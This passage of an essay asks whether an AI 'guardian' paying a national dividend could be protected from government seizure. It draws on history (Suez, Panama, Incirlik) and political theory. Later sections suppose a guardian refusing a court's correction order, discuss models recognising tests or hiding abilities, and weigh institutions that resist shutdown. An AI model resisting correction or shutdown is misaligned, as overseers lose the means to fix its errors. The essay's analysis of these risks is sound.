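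Reaching a site on the Moon would take an attacker days at least, and only a few states could try. But those states also control the supplies the site would need. A guardian on Mars would need dishes on Earth to communicate, like those of NASA's Deep Space Network, which has stations in California, Spain and Australia. If the operators of the few comparable networks refused to carry its messages, it couldn't send orders or payments to anyone on Earth, though it might keep running for years.

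### If industry in space could maintain itself

All of this assumes the guardian needs regular deliveries from Earth. If robots could mine the Moon and build new servers, power plants and spacecraft there, no state could disable the guardian by refusing to sell chips or launch rockets. The guardian could replace satellites after an attack, and an order to its former owner would have little effect.

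Such an industry would require much more than today's projects have achieved. Blue Origin has made solar cells from imitation lunar soil, but nobody has made a modern processor off Earth. The self-sustaining AI systems in Cotra's forecast could start with existing mines and factories on Earth. On the Moon, they would have to bring or build everything, and governments could refuse to allow the launches needed to carry the first machines.

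Governments would also have a strong reason to refuse. Once the industry could maintain itself, no state could shut it down by cutting off supplies, even if the guardian made terrible mistakes or started pursuing goals of its own. States that feared this would do best to act while the machines still needed deliveries. Even an independent guardian would need banks on Earth to carry out its orders.

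## Does any arrangement remove the need for force?

Treaties, encryption, foreign copies and deep tunnels can slow a government that wants to stop the guardian, but a government that keeps trying will probably succeed unless somebody with weapons resists. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes would have expected this. He wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words," because people who gain by breaking a promise have little reason to keep it unless they fear punishment.

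Hobbes's answer was a sovereign strong enough to make everyone else keep their agreements. That works for a contract between two merchants, but the dividend is the sovereign's own promise. Hobbes thought such a promise could not bind the sovereign, because whoever can make a law can also repeal it, so anyone "bound to himself only is not bound".

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within a territory. By that definition, an unarmed guardian can use only the force that the state provides, such as police who would arrest a minister for diverting the fund. A guardian with its own army would break the monopoly, and few states would let anyone build such an army.

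Even a very optimistic case for lasting AI institutions includes force. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue fixed goals for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the power to defend itself. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The institution could then watch possible rivals cheaply and stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing institution.

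They argue only that lasting stability is feasible with this much force, and they think less might be enough. But they assume the great powers have already agreed, and they consider reaching that agreement a much larger obstacle than the cost. A single country that wants to protect its dividend has no such coalition behind it.

### How courts manage without a sword

Some institutions bind governments without weapons. In May 1788 Alexander Hamilton, defending the proposed US Constitution, argued in *Federalist 78* that the courts would be its least dangerous branch. He wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse, while judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". He admitted that judges depend on the executive to carry out their rulings.

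Yet governments often obey courts on matters they care about. In September 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Prime Minister Boris Johnson had acted unlawfully in suspending Parliament for five weeks during the dispute over Brexit. Johnson said he strongly disagreed, and the judges could not have reopened Parliament by force, but it met again the next day.

When officials defy a court, someone else may have to force them to comply. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas, and then a mob, kept nine black students out of a high school in Little Rock that was under a federal court order to admit them. President Dwight Eisenhower sent about a thousand paratroopers to get the students in. The court could rely on an army because the federal government had authority over Arkansas, but the government that owes the dividend has no higher government over it.

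The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1741 that the governed always outnumber their governors, so even a tyrant has to persuade the palace guards. A minister who wants to halve the dividend needs treasury staff to change the payment list and banks to process it. The people involved may each ask whether the order is lawful, because they could lose their jobs or their freedom for obeying an unlawful one. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. A guardian that publicly declared a cut illegal could help officials to refuse together, as a court ruling does.

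Voters can also punish a breach, if they agree that one has happened. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that a ruler respects limits when citizens would act together against any violation, and that the ruler's best reply is to divide them. Suppose the government stopped paying the 20 million richest residents, which would free $20 billion a year, and shared half of that among the other 30 million. Each of them would get an extra $333 a year, so most voters would gain from the breach. A rule of equal payments to everyone makes such a breach easier to spot, but the majority might still support the breach.

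In Alaska, voters' anger did not restore a dividend after the government cut it. The state has paid residents a yearly share of its oil-funded savings since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, and each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the dividend law could not force the government to spend the money. The cut made Walker unpopular, though he had other troubles as well, and he abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018. The winner, Mike Dunleavy, had promised full dividends. But legislators also had to pay for schools and other services in a state with no income tax, and they kept paying smaller dividends afterward than the old formula required.

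A government may also obey a court because it may need the court later. Every party expects to lose an election eventually and wants judges who will protect it when it does. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg calls this a form of insurance. The Red Cross survives partly because host states want its services. A guardian that only paid dividends would offer politicians less, but one that also checked election spending or protected the opposition's funding might give both sides a reason to keep it.

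### When restraint fails

A large enough parliamentary majority can change the law rather than disobey a court. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, which let it amend the constitution alone. That October the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on large public-sector severance payments. In November parliament passed the tax again and took away most of the court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget.

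Fidesz didn't need officials to break the law, because parliament had changed it. Officials' habit of obeying the law would likewise work against a guardian once parliament had repealed its mandate.

Officials matter less if the government can replace them with machines. Finnveden and colleagues note that some regimes fall because their soldiers or security forces turn against them or stand aside, and that AI systems loyal to the regime would remove this danger. They see this as a way to make an institution stable. It would also make a government harder to restrain, since Hume's tyrant would no longer have to persuade his guards. Armed drones, unlike the Alpha unit, would refuse an order only if their designers had trained them to and the government had not retrained them.

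A parliament could require the state's AI systems to reject unlawful orders, and a payment system might then refuse to halve the dividend. But these systems would run on hardware the government controls, so they would have the same weakness as the guardian. Courts' success with human officials is therefore a poor guide to how an unarmed guardian would do in a largely automated state.

### Suez and Panama

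An outside state can supply the force instead. A *guarantor* promises to defend an arrangement, with its army if necessary. In 1956, Britain and France used force to try to reverse Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal Company. They had made no such promise, but the British government and French citizens owned most of the company.

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company on 26 July, and his men took over its offices while he was still announcing this on the radio. Most of the foreign pilots walked out in September, but Egypt kept the ships moving. Britain and France then made a secret plan with Israel, which invaded Egypt on 29 October. British and French troops landed a week later, supposedly to separate the two sides.

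They were winning the battle when the United States stopped them. President Eisenhower, who had not known of the plan, refused to support the pound and blocked Britain's access to a loan from the International Monetary Fund. Britain lost nearly $280 million of its gold and dollar reserves in November alone. It agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November, and the last British and French troops left before Christmas. Egypt kept the canal and later compensated the shareholders.

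Ships had kept using the canal after Nasser took it, but Egypt sank vessels in it during the invasion and closed it for about five months. An attempt to rescue a guardian could fail in the same way, because the host could destroy the servers while the guarantor's troops were still landing. The designers would also have to ask who could stop the guarantor. Britain could be stopped, even though it had nuclear weapons, because it needed dollars.

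In 1977 the United States agreed to hand the Panama Canal to Panama at the end of 1999. A separate treaty with no end date guarantees that the canal will stay neutral and open to ships of all nations. The US Senate added a condition that lets either country use military force in Panama to reopen the canal if anything closes it or interferes with its operation. A guardian would need a clause this broad, because a host could stop it without formally seizing anything.

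The guarantee is believable because about 40% of American container traffic uses the canal. The United States has also shown that it will send troops. When it invaded Panama in December 1989 to remove the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, President George H. W. Bush gave protecting the canal treaties as one reason. But a guarantor strong enough to protect the canal can also threaten to take it. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take the canal back.

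A guarantee can work without being certain. In the seizure test, a government sure of stopping the guardian gains 2,000 units and loses 1,100. Suppose a guarantor has a chance q of stepping in, restoring the full dividend at once and imposing another 500 units of cost. Stopping the guardian then loses money on average if

2,000 × (1 − q) < 1,100 + 500q

which means q has to be above 0.36. The difficulty is finding a state that would run even that risk for other people's dividends, and whose promise 50 governments in a row would believe. The assurances that Ukraine received when it gave up its Soviet warheads did not oblige anyone to fight for it. Russia, which had given one of them, seized Crimea in 2014, and the United States and Britain sent no troops to take it back.

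### American bombs and Turkish electricity

A guarantor could station its forces beside the guardian, so that they would already be there if the host state tried to seize it. The United States has such a force at Incirlik, an air base it shares with Turkey. According to the South China Morning Post's *Coup attempt in Turkey raises a nuclear concern at US air base*, the base held the largest American stockpile of nuclear weapons abroad.

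On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A tanker plane from Incirlik air base refuelled the rebel jets that bombed parliament. *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016) describes how American aircraft were on missions over Syria and Iraq when the control tower that would guide them back lost power. The base's Turkish commander asked the Americans there for asylum. They refused, and the Turkish authorities later arrested him.

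The Turkish government sealed off Incirlik Air Base for several hours, stopped all flights and cut the mains electricity (WGBH, *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations*, 2017). Power returned on 22 July, six days later (U.S. Air Force, *Power restored at Incirlik Air Base*). A spokesperson for Erdoğan's office said the security measures were there to prevent more violence (Fortune, 2016). Turkey was not trying to take the bombs or drive the Americans out.

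Generators kept aircraft flying against Islamic State during the outage, and a military spokesman called its effect "exceedingly minimal", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*. But Power Magazine's *Turmoil in Turkey Cuts Power to U.S. Military Base* noted that bringing in generator fuel by air indefinitely would be complicated, and that American officials were already planning for a possible move. Employees who lived off base could not get to work during the lockdown (Rumbaugh, 2016, *Lights Out Incirlik Fitness Center continues operations*), a smaller problem but one that would matter to a data centre.

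Force deters only acts serious enough to justify using it. Nuclear weapons were no use against a six-day power cut, because nobody would start a war with an ally over it. A host could cut a guardian's power for a week, blame a fault, and let the government send out one round of half payments without giving the guarantor good reason to use force.

Other surrounding states have put more pressure on American forces, with mixed results:

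| Place | What the surrounding state cut off | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Berlin, 1948–49 | Roads, railways, canals and much of the electricity | About 11 months | The Soviet Union gave up after aircraft had kept the city supplied |
| Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, from 1964 | Water | Permanently | The US Navy built a desalination plant and stayed |
| Turkey, 1975–78 | Permission to operate at most American bases | About three years | Congress lifted its arms embargo on Turkey |
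| Incirlik, 2016 | Mains electricity | Six days | Turkey restored the power |

Guantánamo is the best evidence that a foreign force can stay in a country whose government wants it gone. Cuba refuses to cash the yearly rent cheques but can't end the lease alone. However, the base has a harbour, and the world's largest navy supplies it. Few countries could supply an AI guardian this way, and those that could would need a strong reason to keep doing it.

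The troops could deter a seizure even if they would lose the fight. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling asked what a few thousand American soldiers in West Berlin could do against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he answered, and their deaths would have brought the rest of the American military into the war. A few hundred soldiers from a powerful country might protect a data centre in the same way. Armed robots would be a weaker deterrent, because voters at home would not demand revenge for them.

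### Who controls the protective force?

The designers could instead give the guardian its own protective force, perhaps of armed drones. But the drones would need bases, spare parts and ammunition, all within some state's reach, so the force would need protection too. Hobbes noticed a similar regress. He wrote that setting up a judge with the power to punish the sovereign creates "a new sovereign", and then a third is needed to punish the second, "and so continually without end".

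Defeating the host would also take a lot of weapons. Suppose the country with the dividend has a $1 trillion economy and spends 2% of it a year on its military. Matching that spending would cost $20 billion a year, or 40% of the dividend. A guardian with such an army and its own income, strong enough to overrule parliament, would meet most of Weber's definition of a state. The residents would have a new, unelected sovereign, and its promise to pay them would be the kind Hobbes thought could not bind.

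For decades, Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk had founded. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and pushed two others out in 1971 and 1997. After the 1960 coup, the new rulers put Prime Minister Adnan Menderes on trial and hanged him. The 1960 and 1980 coups each led to a new constitution, so the army helped rewrite the rules it was supposed to protect. An AI guardian might follow its instructions more faithfully than generals do, but the residents would have nothing else to rely on.

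### If the guardian is wrong

Stopping a guardian is also how people would correct it. Suppose the guardian mistakenly decides that 1% of residents have died or moved away, so 500,000 people lose their dividend. A court orders it to pay them. If its designers taught it to distrust instructions from the state, it might treat the order as a trick to drain the fund. Officials could switch off and repair ordinary software, but not a guardian that was safe from seizure.

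Circumstances might also change even if the guardian works perfectly. A country under invasion might need the $50 billion for its defence, and most residents might agree to give it up. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution should lapse after 19 years so that one generation could not bind the next. Few countries have gone that far, but nearly all let later generations amend their constitutions.

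Correction would matter less if the designers could confirm in advance that the guardian would do what they intended. Nobody can currently do this even for ordinary AI models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have undetected severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful goals that affect their behaviour across many situations. The report also lists ways this could be wrong. For example, models might have hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

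METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR says the company made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

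The main reason for METR's reassurance would not apply to a guardian, because defending a fund against a government's hackers for two centuries would require far greater abilities than those of the models METR reviewed. Better tests may come, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether its training simply taught it to pass them.

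Even a guardian that starts with good goals could drift from them, because it has to keep learning about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest ways to prevent this, such as regularly resetting AI systems to a tested version and having several copies check each other. They think these would probably work, but admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. A 0.1% yearly chance of going seriously wrong would add up to about 18% over 200 years, and if nobody could stop the guardian, the error might never be corrected.

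### Making seizure slow, public and costly

Officials would do the same thing to the machines whether they seized them for repairs or for repeal, so the designers can't simply allow one and forbid the other. They can make the two differ in how fast each happens and in what the government gains.

For urgent repairs, a court could pause the guardian for, say, sixty days while the treasury kept paying the full dividend to everyone on the last agreed list. The government would save no money by asking for a pause it didn't need. If the government cut the payments during the pause, residents could tell the foreign trustees, who would then release the bond the state had deposited abroad.

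Repeal should take much longer. Sweden changes its constitution by passing the same amendment twice, with a general election in between. A guardian could have a similar rule, with a notice period longer than the two years in Estonia's data embassy treaty. The foreign sites that hold shares of its key would agree to shut it down only after the second vote. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist all changes except those made in a few approved ways, such as democratic voting.

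A lawful way out also makes seizure less attractive. In the seizure test, a government sure of stopping the guardian today comes out 900 units ahead. If it waits five years for a lawful repeal, it avoids the retaliation but still loses the guardian's other services, worth 30 a year. In today's terms, the repeal is worth

(2,000 − 600) ÷ 1.05⁵ ≈ 1,097

so a government that is sure of winning both votes would rather wait. If its chance of winning them is below about 82%, it does better by seizing the guardian now. The lawful route therefore satisfies popular governments, and the designers still have to deter unpopular ones. A large enough bond, which the state would get back after a lawful repeal but lose after a seizure, would do this on paper.

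The plan might not work on a government that looks only four years ahead. Such a government would get nothing from a repeal that took five years, and it might not miss a bond it could not have spent in that time. If it also had the army on its side, only officials, voters or a guarantor could stop it. The plan still relies on force in the background, including the force of the countries protecting the foreign sites and the bond.

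The designers could start with weak protection and strengthen it as they learned whether the guardian deserved it. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution can build up its stability this way, securing a few decades first and centuries later. That would give people time to find mistakes while they were still easy to fix. But an opponent could also end the dividend most easily during this early period.

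A dividend that voters can repeal is no longer strictly permanent. If the chance of a lawful repeal were one in ten every 25 years, the dividend would have a 43% chance of lasting two centuries, even if no government ever interfered with the machines.
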